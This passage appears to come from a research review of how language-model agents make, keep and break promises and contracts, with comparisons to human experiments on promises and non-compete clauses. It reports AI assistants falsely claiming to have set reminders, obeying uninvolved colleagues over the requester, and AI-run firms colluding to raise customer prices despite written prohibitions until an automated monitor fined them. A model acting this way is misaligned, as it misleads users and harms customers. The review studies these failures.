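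The scoring rule comes from philosophy and older work on software agents. A promise belongs to the requester who received it, so only the requester, someone they name, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can cancel it. By default, the requester's manager cannot cancel it. If a colleague reports that the requester has cancelled, the assistant should check with the requester.

The table gives results when no policy is stated. In the last column, the requester cancels, and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

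| Model | Dropped it though nobody cancelled | Did it after the requester cancelled | Did it because a colleague revived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 8% |

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen often acknowledged a cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. It seems to have lost track of the cancellation rather than rejected it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-6.1 Sol never made this mistake with the requester, but they were too quick to obey other people. They dropped the promise after a direct cancellation by an uninvolved colleague in 89 and 83 per cent of cases. (Some of the failures in the first column come from a request to post an announcement without its text, which several models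 reasonably asked for.)

Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt about who may cancel a request. Like a contract narrative, it stated a rule that nothing enforced. GPT-6.1 Sol's share of fully correct responses rose from 50 to 81 per cent, and the larger Qwen's from 35 to 63. But the paragraph did little for models that forgot cancellations, and it made GPT-6 Luna more likely to carry out properly cancelled promises, which it did 21 per cent of the time without the paragraph and 49 per cent with it. Text that stresses how binding promises are can apparently lead a model to keep promises that nobody wants kept.

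Further tests separated the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of knowing the facts. Reminding models whom they had promised made them obey the wrong people less often, but it did not reduce how often they acted on cancelled promises. That fell only when models had a record of whether the promise still stood. When models kept this record themselves, four of the five stopped acting on cancelled promises. Luna responded correctly 49 per cent of the time with the policy alone and 83 per cent when it also kept a record.

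### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes can't keep a promise to remind someone tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the system can carry out. A promise can be empty because the model lacks the tool, because it won't be running at the time, or because the promise depends on someone the model can't instruct, as in "a colleague will call you back". An empty commitment can be identified as soon as the model makes it, unlike the broken promises in games.

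The researchers gave models 293 requests that invite such promises, like asking for a reminder to pay the rent. Some setups offered no tools, while others included a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff. The researchers also counted two related failures: the model claims to have set a reminder when it hasn't, or it promises one but never uses the scheduler it has.

With no tools and no description of the system's limits, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, but it was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. These rates do not apply to ordinary conversations. The researchers found no requests that passed review in two large collections of chat logs, so they wrote about half of the test requests and took the rest from voice assistants and customer support.

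Telling the open models when they run and what they can remember nearly halved their failures on impossible requests, but made no difference when the model only had to use an available scheduler. Explicitly instructing models to use the tool or decline prevented most failures, but also made them refuse more requests they could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better and led to fewer such refusals.

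### Why the rates of broken promises differ so much

Qwen's 13.3 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 56.6 per cent of assigned announcements that models broke in Shi and colleagues' single decisions, because the two studies count broken promises differently. A player who promises 15 tokens and gives 12 has kept its promise by Seyedin and colleagues' standard but broken it by Shi and colleagues'. The instruction to maximise one's own points can't explain the difference between the two rates, because all the game experiments included it.

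What that instruction recommends depends on repetition. In El Mir and colleagues' game, one betrayal more than halved the others' willingness to hunt stag in the next round, so a liar who needed their help would have been less likely to get it. Some models take repetition into account. In the last round of Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, a Qwen player kept all its tokens on the grounds that no later round remained for cooperation or punishment.

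It matters whether a model writes its own promises, partly because it can then choose to promise only what it already intends to do. Models in Shi and colleagues' study couldn't do this because their announcements were assigned. *When Agents Lie* showed that models can still break promises they write themselves. In Wei and colleagues' chat, Llama did not keep 64 per cent of its uncancelled promises, even though they appeared in the conversation as its own earlier replies.

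The consequences of breaking a promise partly depend on who can see it. The hunters saw every message alongside every action, so one round was enough to expose a liar. Workers in the hierarchical game saw only total contributions, and nobody outside a private deal could observe it.

The type of game may matter most, since keeping a promise to cooperate can be a player's best choice in Stag Hunt but never in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In the office tasks, the assistant had nothing to gain by keeping or breaking a promise, and its failures came from forgetting, obeying the wrong person or lacking a tool. A fine might deter a player who breaks promises for profit, but it would not help an assistant that has forgotten a cancellation or has no way to send a reminder.

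## Contracts that change the payoffs

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues let models write contracts that moved points between players, and their software applied the terms to the scores. Few researchers had tried this with language models before. CoopEval cites two workshop papers, one from 2023 and one from 2024. In the 2024 paper, *Get It Cooperating*, agents proposed commitments and lost rewards if they broke them.

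### Four games

CoopEval tests six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games.

| Game | Rules | All defect | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 1 each | 2 each |
| Public goods | Three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and which they share equally. | 1 each | 1.5 each |
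| Traveler's Dilemma | Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. | 2 each | 5 each |
| Trust | An investor has given a trader 1 point and may add 4 more. The trader quadruples the investment and either splits the result or keeps it. | 4 each | 10 each |

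A player always scores more by defecting in the first two games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the best reply to a price of 5 is 4, the best reply to 4 is 3, and so on down to 2. In the trust game, only the trader always gains by defecting, but an investor who foresees this should refuse to add the 4 points. The prompts left out the names of the games and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, so a model couldn't cooperate just because it recognised a familiar name.

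### From proposal to payment

Each model first proposes a contract, which assigns a whole number of points to each action. If the number is positive, anyone who takes the action collects that many points from the other players. If it is negative, the player gives that many points to them. The models then vote for as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, and the software breaks ties at random. Each model next decides whether to sign, and the contract takes effect only if everyone does. Finally, the models choose their actions, and the software adds the transfers to the game's payoffs.

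Suppose the contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma requires any player who defects to give the other player 2 points. If only one player defects, the defector loses 2 points and the cooperator gains 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| First player's points | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **First player defects** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

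The first player gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the second player does, so cooperation is dominant. The same is true with any fine above 1 point. If both players cooperate, neither is fined.

Signing this contract can't hurt a player who expects both sides to act in their own interest. If the other player signs too, each earns 2 points instead of 1, and if the other refuses, the signature has no effect. But if each expects the other to refuse, neither gains by signing, so mutual refusal followed by mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under a contract, but they point out that the proof doesn't rule out the worse one.

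### What the mechanisms achieved

The other three mechanisms also give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players meet new partners and see those partners' past choices. In one version, they also see the history of the people those partners had played. Under mediation, a player may let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's plan. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The models proposed mediators and voted on them, as they did with contracts.

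The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, calculated from their average points. Zero corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, this figure also equals the share of cooperative choices.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
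| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partners' choices only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its decisions in most games. Its cooperation accounts for most of the 0.10 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

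Contracts had the highest average, followed by mediation, but almost all of their lead came from the public goods game. The two were nearly equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did better than either in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so small gaps in the table may be noise.

### Why some contracts are harder to write

The payoffs help explain which contracts the models got right. In a two-player game, a contract's effect depends only on the difference between the numbers it attaches to the actions. Charging 2 points for defecting has the same effect as paying 2 for cooperating, because the other player provides the points either way.

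In the public goods game, a player who contributes a point loses half a point after receiving their share of the pool. Any whole-number contract that favours contributing shifts the payoffs by at least 1 point, which is enough to outweigh that loss. Tewolde and colleagues found that 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation dominant.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference has to be at least 2 points to make cooperation dominant, and 81 per cent of proposals achieved this. The failures came from Qwen3 30B, whose contracts made mutual cooperation an equilibrium without making cooperation dominant. The only whole-number difference that does this is 1 point, which leaves both actions with equal payoffs, so Qwen's contracts seem to have offset the temptation to defect without exceeding it.

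The trust game requires a much larger change in payoffs. A trader who keeps the full investment earns 20 points instead of 10, so the contract must move at least 10 points to make sharing as good as keeping. Claude proposed an adequate contract 83 per cent of the time, and the other models did so 50 to 67 per cent of the time. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the highest price becomes dominant if the contract favours it by 2 points over a price of 4 and by 3 points over each of the two lowest prices. Claude's contracts usually made the highest price the best reply to itself, but not to every other price.

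Only the winning contract takes effect, so one good proposal is often enough. In most games, at least one contract won everyone's approval between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and the models signed the winning contract even more often. The trust game was the exception. The models were right not to sign every contract. For example, one contract in the published prompts deducts 6 points for choosing A0 and adds 11 for choosing A1. A0 is cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt, so that contract would make defecting even more profitable.

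### Where models failed

GPT-4o did worst. It sometimes identified an action as dominant but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In the Traveler's Dilemma with contracts, it averaged 2.3 points, while the two versions of Gemini averaged 4.8 and 5.3. GPT-4o and Qwen also often declined to delegate to a mediator that would have benefited them.

Claude had a different problem, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as occasionally being too nice under contracts. It averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had cooperated. The reported uncertainty is ±0.62. If this is the spread over the three repetitions, Claude must have averaged less than 0.5 in at least one of them, which is lower than any payoff in the game without transfers. In that case, it must have been transferring points to other players under a contract it had signed.

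Tewolde and colleagues also tested Stag Hunt, where the average score rose from 3.7 to 4.3 points out of 5 with contracts, compared with 4.8 with repetition and 4.7 with mediation. Qwen gained nothing from contracts in this game. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, which is a concern for using contracts outside such small games.

### Selection for high payoffs

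People who choose models for their agents will tend to switch to those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. All six models start with equal shares of a population, and each model's share then grows or shrinks over 1,000 steps depending on how well it does against the current mix. The models themselves don't change.

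Without a mechanism, selection removed the few cooperators, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With contracts, the average rose from 0.80 to almost 1, and mediation and repetition also reached 0.99 or more. The initial gap between contracts and repetition was therefore largely due to weaker models, which selection removes. The method can't be applied to reputation, where partners change every round.

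A model's good result in a mixed population can depend on exploiting weaker models or collecting payments from them, which works only while those models remain. In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

### What the models gave as their grounds

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 types of justification, allowing any number of types per decision. They left out the Gemini model run without reasoning because it gave no explanations. For most decisions, the models cited their own payoff or equilibrium play as at least part of the justification, and in the public goods game they mentioned their own payoff in about 90 per cent of decisions. They hardly ever cited conforming to social norms, reducing inequality or beating the other player.

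This supports the idea that models subtract a penalty from their payoffs and pick the better option, one of the three ways a contract narrative might work. It is weaker evidence about what models would do by default, because the prompts told them to maximise their own points.

The results also may not show that enforcement itself increases cooperation. Each model read in its last prompt that everyone had signed and what it would lose by each action, so it would presumably have made the same choice if the software had never applied the transfers. For a single decision, the exact amounts, the neutral labels and the instruction to maximise points may be more important differences from Cobben and colleagues' unenforced contracts than enforcement is.

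### A sanctioning group that players can avoid

In CoopEval, a contract bound the players only if all of them signed it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* instead let each player choose whether to face sanctions. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and each had 20 tokens per round. Before contributing in each round, every copy joined one of two groups. In one group, members could spend tokens to punish or reward each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent took 3 tokens from a punished member or gave 1 to a rewarded member. The other group had no sanctions. Each group's contributions were increased by 60 per cent and shared only among its own members.

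The sanctions were strong enough that they could make contributing everything better than contributing nothing. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens costs a player about 15.4 after their share of the pool. A player who contributes nothing loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing them. But each punisher would rather leave the expense to somebody else, and the models used rewards more often than punishments. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model punished more than 0.88 times per reward.

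| Model | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

OpenAI's o1-mini contributed little and usually avoided the group where others could punish it. In one example, it justified contributing nothing on the grounds that the group it had chosen had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". It averaged 39.8 tokens per round, while Llama averaged 46.8. Players would get 40 if nobody contributed or punished anyone, so o1-mini did slightly worse than that.

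The study's conclusion that reasoning models become free-riders fits o1-mini better than o3-mini with medium reasoning, which always joined and never contributed as little. The o1-preview figures come from a single run. All these models are now old, and the reasoning models in CoopEval usually signed contracts that benefited them. Still, the experiment shows that strong penalties may achieve little if the players most likely to free-ride can opt out.

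### Written rules against enforced rules

Few experiments compare a rule that exists only in the prompt with one that software enforces. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) does so in a simulated market. The rules were meant to make firms compete rather than cooperate, because cooperation between them raises prices for customers.

Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly decide how much of two products to make. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its cheaper product is its rival's more expensive one. Each product's price in dollars is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the number of units the two firms make in total. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Each product then sells for about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. If the firms instead divide the market,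 each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 per round.

Firms are tempted to divide the market, but the division is unstable in a single round. A firm that also makes 20 units of its rival's product earns $2,000, while the rival's profit drops by $600. For the firms, this is much like a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may be able to sustain the division if the game is repeated.

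The researchers tested three conditions. In the first, firms received no rules. In the second, every prompt included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that regulators might monitor decisions but named no fine. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and could issue warnings, impose fines or suspend a firm. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200.

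A firm that earns $1,800 by dividing the market makes about $356 more than it would by competing. The first level of fine, 35 per cent, costs it $630, so dividing the market becomes less profitable than competing if the firm expects to be fined more than about 56 per cent of the time. At the highest level, a probability of 20 per cent is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing copies of themselves and each other. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

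| Firms | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

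The written rules made little difference on average. They seemed to help with two copies of Grok and to backfire with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, but each of these results rests on only 15 runs. Enforcement reduced the score in all six pairings. The more specialised firm put about 82 per cent of its production into one product without rules, 81 per cent with written rules and 67 per cent with enforcement, compared with 64 per cent in the competitive equilibrium.

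The threat alone did not make the firms comply. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, starting on average around the fifth round. The fines appeared in later prompts, so the models could adjust.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions in a prompt do not reliably bind models that are trying to maximise profit. But their comparison of written and enforced rules doesn't isolate enforcement, because the prompts also differed. The enforced prompts listed possible penalties, reported each firm's standing every round and advised it to "diversify across commodities". The written rules named no penalty and told the firm to maximise its own profit. A fourth condition could have shown the same notices and fines without deducting any money. Comparing this contract narrative with the enforced rules would show how much the deductions themselves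 contributed.

The study found that this combination of fines, feedback and advice was enough to curb collusion in one small market, and that one particular notice was not. A better notice might have worked, so the study does not prove that strict enforcement is required, although *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes it as doing so. The same review points out that studies of this kind often involve only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

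The scoring can also miss collusion, because it measures only how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each product's market is, both of which the program monitored. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, the same as when they divide the market. Each firm would earn $1,500, more than by competing, but the collusion score would be 0. The program might still have caught them, because it also looked for firms whose quantities stayed close together. The reported profits don't show whether this happened. The "profit excess" figures, between 22 and 27, match a whole run's profit divided by the competitive profit of a single round, so they don't show how far profits exceeded the competitive level.

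### What a contract can't cover

Rules that miss some harmful behaviour are common outside simulated markets. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that this limits what even the best-designed contracts can achieve among self-interested agents. In their example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both agents to take part, but it can't specify how hard they work if nobody can observe their effort.

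Suppose, for illustration, that both agents take part, and that working hard lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. If neither works hard, each earns 3 points, and if both do, each earns 4. An agent that slacks while the other works earns 5 and leaves the other with 2. The contract has ruled out the worst behaviour, but the agents now face another Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to work hard. Self-interested agents will both slack and earn 3 points each, which economists call a second-best outcome.

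Huang and colleagues generalise this with a theorem about contracts that can't distinguish between some circumstances that call for different actions. If every available contract leaves some chance that the best joint action isn't an equilibrium, self-interested agents will on average fall short of the highest possible total payoff. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the argument depends on how often real contracts are incomplete in this way. They consider complete contracts unrealistic, but acknowledge that the result fails where a contract can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. It fails in CoopEval's games, for example, because the contracts there could attach a payment to every action.

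The proposed remedy is prosocial agents, which value the total as well as their own points. Such an agent maximises

own points + λ × (everyone's points),

where a larger λ means more concern for the group. Working hard costs the agent 1 point and raises the total by 1, so it is worthwhile if λ is above 1. At that level, the agent values the other's points more than half as much as its own. It will then work hard even though no contract can check.

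Huang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of shared resources and in Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt scenarios. In one version of the scenarios, each action came with a choice of high or low effort that the other side couldn't observe. They report that contracts encouraged cooperation and that prosocial agents made further gains under every type of contract in the resource simulations. They also found that the models' own contracts fell well short of the best possible ones.

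Prosocial agents are vulnerable to selfish ones. In the effort example, an agent that works hard for a slacker earns 2 points instead of 3. Huang and colleagues therefore want ways to certify an agent's cooperativeness to the agents it deals with. If λ were only a sentence in a private system prompt, the other agent could not check it.

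## How people respond to promises and unenforceable contracts

People often keep agreements that nobody can enforce. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human habits about promises and contracts. Experiments on people don't prove anything about models, but they are a useful comparison because some of them separate causes that the model experiments do not.

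### Talk and punishment over a shared resource

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words, and political theorists have often assumed that people can't credibly commit to resisting a strong temptation unless an outside authority enforces the commitment. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) questioned this assumption for shared resources such as fisheries, where nobody else can use what one person takes. Montero-Porras and colleagues' extraction game poses the same problem.

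A conference version from 1991 describes groups that could only talk, either once or repeatedly, groups that could only impose sanctions on each other, and groups that could do both. According to *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman and colleagues, 2014), a major thesis of this research is that non-binding talk is a powerful tool for managing a shared resource, perhaps powerful enough to make an outside regulator unnecessary.

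A later experiment supports the claim about talk but not the use of sanctions. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* tested punishment between players, with and without non-binding agreements, in a game where costs and benefits were not proportional to a player's contribution. Punishment increased neither cooperation nor the yield of the resource, whether or not players could make agreements. The agreements worked significantly better.

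People who share a resource over many rounds may keep an agreement for selfish reasons, because breaking it could end the others' cooperation. Experiments in which strangers meet only once remove that motive.

### A promise between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a trust game for money. Player A decides whether to trust player B. If A does, B either keeps the money or rolls a die, which costs B 4 dollars and usually benefits A.

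| Choices | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust B | 5 | 5 |
| A trusts B, and B keeps the money | 0 | 14 |
| A trusts B, and B rolls | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 10 |

Player A first decides whether to trust player B. If A does, B either keeps the money or rolls a die, which gives A 10 dollars on average. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B was selfish or the roll was unlucky. A selfish B would keep the money, and an A who foresaw this would not trust B. In some sessions, one player could first write the other a message in their own words. Another version paid each player 7 dollars if A did not trust B.

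| Version | B chose to roll | A chose to trust | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars each without trust, no messages | 44% | 56% | 20% |
| 5 dollars, B writes to A | 67% | 74% | 50% |
| 5 dollars, A writes to B | 39% | 67% | 26% |
| 7 dollars each without trust, no messages | 25% | 23% | 8% |
| 7 dollars, B writes to A | 49% | 47% | 31% |

Messages helped only when they came from the player who could break a promise. Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't. Part of that gap probably arose because Bs who planned to keep the money may have avoided making a promise they would break. But that alone can't explain why more Bs rolled overall when they could write to A.

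The players might also have been trying to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to rule this out, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the idea that people dislike giving others less than those others expected. Suppose that disappointing A by 1 dollar costs B the equivalent of g dollars in guilt, and that B thinks A expects a roll with probability q. A then expects 10q dollars, so keeping the money is worth 14 − 10gq to B, while rolling is worth 10. B should roll if

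g × q > 0.4.

A player with g = 0.5 will roll if q is 0.9 but not if q is 0.7. On this account, a promise works by raising A's expectations, which increases the guilt B would feel for keeping the money.

The players' guesses fit this account. In the 5-dollar version with messages from B, the Bs who rolled guessed, on average, that the As who had trusted them put the chance of a roll at 73 per cent, while the Bs who kept the money guessed 45 per cent. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who intends to roll may assume that others expect it.

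Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation by switching partners. Pairs of students in Germany exchanged short messages, usually promising to roll. The computer then chose one member of each pair to make the decision, with the same payoffs as for player B above, but in euros. In half of the pairs, it gave this decider a new partner from another pair. Only the deciders knew whether a switch had occurred. They could read the new partner's earlier conversation, and did so in 96 per cent of cases.

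A partner who has received a promise expects the same thing whether or not partners are switched. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, a decider should treat someone else's promise to the new partner like their own. If people care about keeping their own word, only a promise they made to that partner should matter.

| Decider's situation | Chose to roll | How strongly the decider thought the partner expected a roll (0 to 1) |
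|---|---|---|
| Promised, same partner | 73% | 0.80 |
| Promised, new partner who had another person's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| Promised, new partner with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |
| Did not promise, same partner | 52% | 0.60 |

Deciders whose new partner had received a promise from someone else knew that the partner was hopeful, but they were hardly more likely to roll than deciders whose new partner had received no promise. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their own promises for its own sake.

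The statistical test behind this conclusion treats each of the six sessions as a single observation. Its result (Z = 2.20) is the highest that six sessions can produce, so deciders who kept their partner rolled more often in every session. However, six sessions are too few to show that expectations were equal, and average expectations were slightly lower after a switch (0.76, compared with 0.80). In one of Vanberg's regressions, the rate of rolling is 43 percentage points higher when the expectation is 1 than when it is 0. Even if this association were entirely causal, the difference in expectations would account for about 2 of the 19 percentage points between the first two rows.

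Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, complicate Vanberg's conclusion. They replaced free messages with a single ready-made promise that a player could send or withhold. Players then behaved much as they did without messages. If people kept promises just because they disliked breaking their word, the ready-made promise should have changed their behaviour too. The researchers found that their results mainly supported guilt aversion over an aversion to lying. A promise may need to be in a person's own words before either party takes it seriously.

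### Contracts that courts won't enforce

Non-compete clauses are a closer parallel to contract narratives. They forbid employees to join a competitor after leaving a job, usually for a fixed period. Some US states, including California, do not enforce them. Employers in those states still use them, and not only to protect trade secrets. Starr testified to the US Senate that the contracts of some janitors, yoga instructors and dog-daycare workers had included non-competes.

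Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, surveyed about 11,500 people in the US labour force. Employees with a non-compete changed jobs less often, and moved to competitors less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They often cited the clause as an important reason for declining offers from competitors, even where no court would have enforced it. The researchers found no sign that these employees searched less or received fewer offers.

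*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier draft, gives the sizes of these differences, which may have changed before publication. Employees without a noncompete clause put their chance of leaving for a competitor within a year at 12.8 per cent on average. Having a clause was associated with an estimate about 2.5 percentage points lower, and the strictness of the state's law made little difference. Employees with a clause said it was a factor in turning down about 40 per cent of their offers from competitors. But about two thirds of people who had ever signed one said it had never affected a decision to stay or leave.

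These are associations, and better employers may be more likely to use the clauses, in which case their employees would stay longer anyway. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, avoided this problem with a field experiment. They made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on behalf of a finance firm, and decided at random whether the contract had no non-compete, one on page seven, or one on the first page that required an extra signature. They required that the firm never enforce the clause. A competing firm later offered the recruiters work.

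Half of the people who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Neither placement of the clause had a detectable effect on moves to the competitor until the first firm reminded its leavers of their remaining obligations. Moves then fell by 36 per cent among people with the prominent clause and 52 per cent among those with the clause on page seven. The abstract instead gives 36 and 52 per cent as the increase from removing the clause, which would mean falls of about 26 and 34 per cent. The effect also appeared in states where the clause is unenforceable. When the firm later released some recruiters at random, they were 20 per cent more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than those it had not yet released.

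Differences in who signed may explain why the hidden clause had the larger effect. Recruiters who saw the prominent clause were 15 per cent less likely to take the job than those offered no non-compete, so the ones who signed may have been those least inclined to obey it. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that many of them believed they wouldn't get caught.

### The part played by mistaken belief

A worker who wrongly thinks a court will enforce a clause can obey it out of self-interest. In the 2018 draft, employees who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. This association shrank sharply once Starr and colleagues accounted for whether the employer had reminded the employee of the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of turning down an offer because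 of the clause.

Correcting employees' beliefs about whether a noncompete clause is enforceable doesn't remove the clause's whole effect. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, told employees whether their clause was enforceable. This changed what employees believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still appeared to be a factor in whether they would take a new job. Some may have feared a lawsuit they would win but could not afford to defend. Others may have felt bound by what they had signed. In the 2018 draft, among people who had ever signed a clause, 9.3 per cent of those with more than a bachelor's degree reported feeling obligated not to join a competitor, compared with 5.9 per cent of those without a bachelor's degree.

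Formal contract language can also make people less likely to keep an agreement. In online experiments by the legal scholars Hoffman and Eigen, people were more likely to back out of an agreement when it included a recital of consideration (a formal statement of what each side gives in exchange), and less likely when they had acknowledged that they were not forming a contract. This may be because people treat a contract as a business arrangement that they can pay to leave, and an informal agreement as a matter of honour.

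### Where the parallel with models holds

A model could learn from human text that contracts usually bind people, without learning the exceptions. If many workers wrongly believe that their non-compete is enforceable, much of what they write about it will reflect that belief. Words such as "binding" and "penalties" could then encourage a model to cooperate, as a reminder encourages a worker to. A contract narrative also has an advantage over a clause deep in a long contract, because the model reads the narrative just before it chooses. An agent that read its contract many steps earlier might behave more like the recruiters before their reminder.

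The parallel with mistaken belief is weaker. Workers can be wrong about the law because it exists whatever their contract claims, but the defence minister's story has no outside law for a model to be wrong about. A prompt closer to the non-compete studies would describe a signed contract and add that no court in either country enforces such agreements. A model that weighs penalties should then act as if there were no contract. If it kept cooperating, contract language or a norm of keeping agreements would be a more likely cause than the penalties.

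Guilt may not apply to models either. Both explanations of promise-keeping are compatible with people trying to avoid guilt, but the model experiments don't show that models feel it. Models might still imitate the behaviour of people who do. The players in the trust game kept promises to strangers who would never learn what they had done, perhaps out of habits formed where reputation does matter, and a model could learn those habits from text.

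The main reason for caution is Vanberg's finding that reading another person's promise had almost no effect on people. A model that reads that it has signed a contract is in some ways in the same position, because it didn't make the commitment itself, whereas workers had at least signed their contracts, even if they hadn't read them. The model might still accept the prompt's claim that the commitment is its own, as some models did with the announcements that Shi and colleagues assigned to them.

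The workers also gave up real money. Signing the hidden clause reduced recruiters' earnings from the two firms by 6.1 per cent on average, whereas a model's gains and losses exist only in the prompt. Unlike an arms treaty, a non-compete mainly protects the employer rather than solving a social dilemma, so a worker's reasons for obeying it may differ from a minister's reasons for keeping a treaty.

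Researchers could run Vanberg's experiment on models with few changes. Two models would exchange promises, and the software would then give half of the deciders a new partner, along with the text of that partner's earlier conversation. A model that kept only the promises it had made itself would resemble Vanberg's students. A model that cooperated equally with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else would be responding to the partner's expectations, or just to the presence of a promise in the text. The promise to the new partner should come from a different model, because a model might treat a promise written by another copy of itself as its own.
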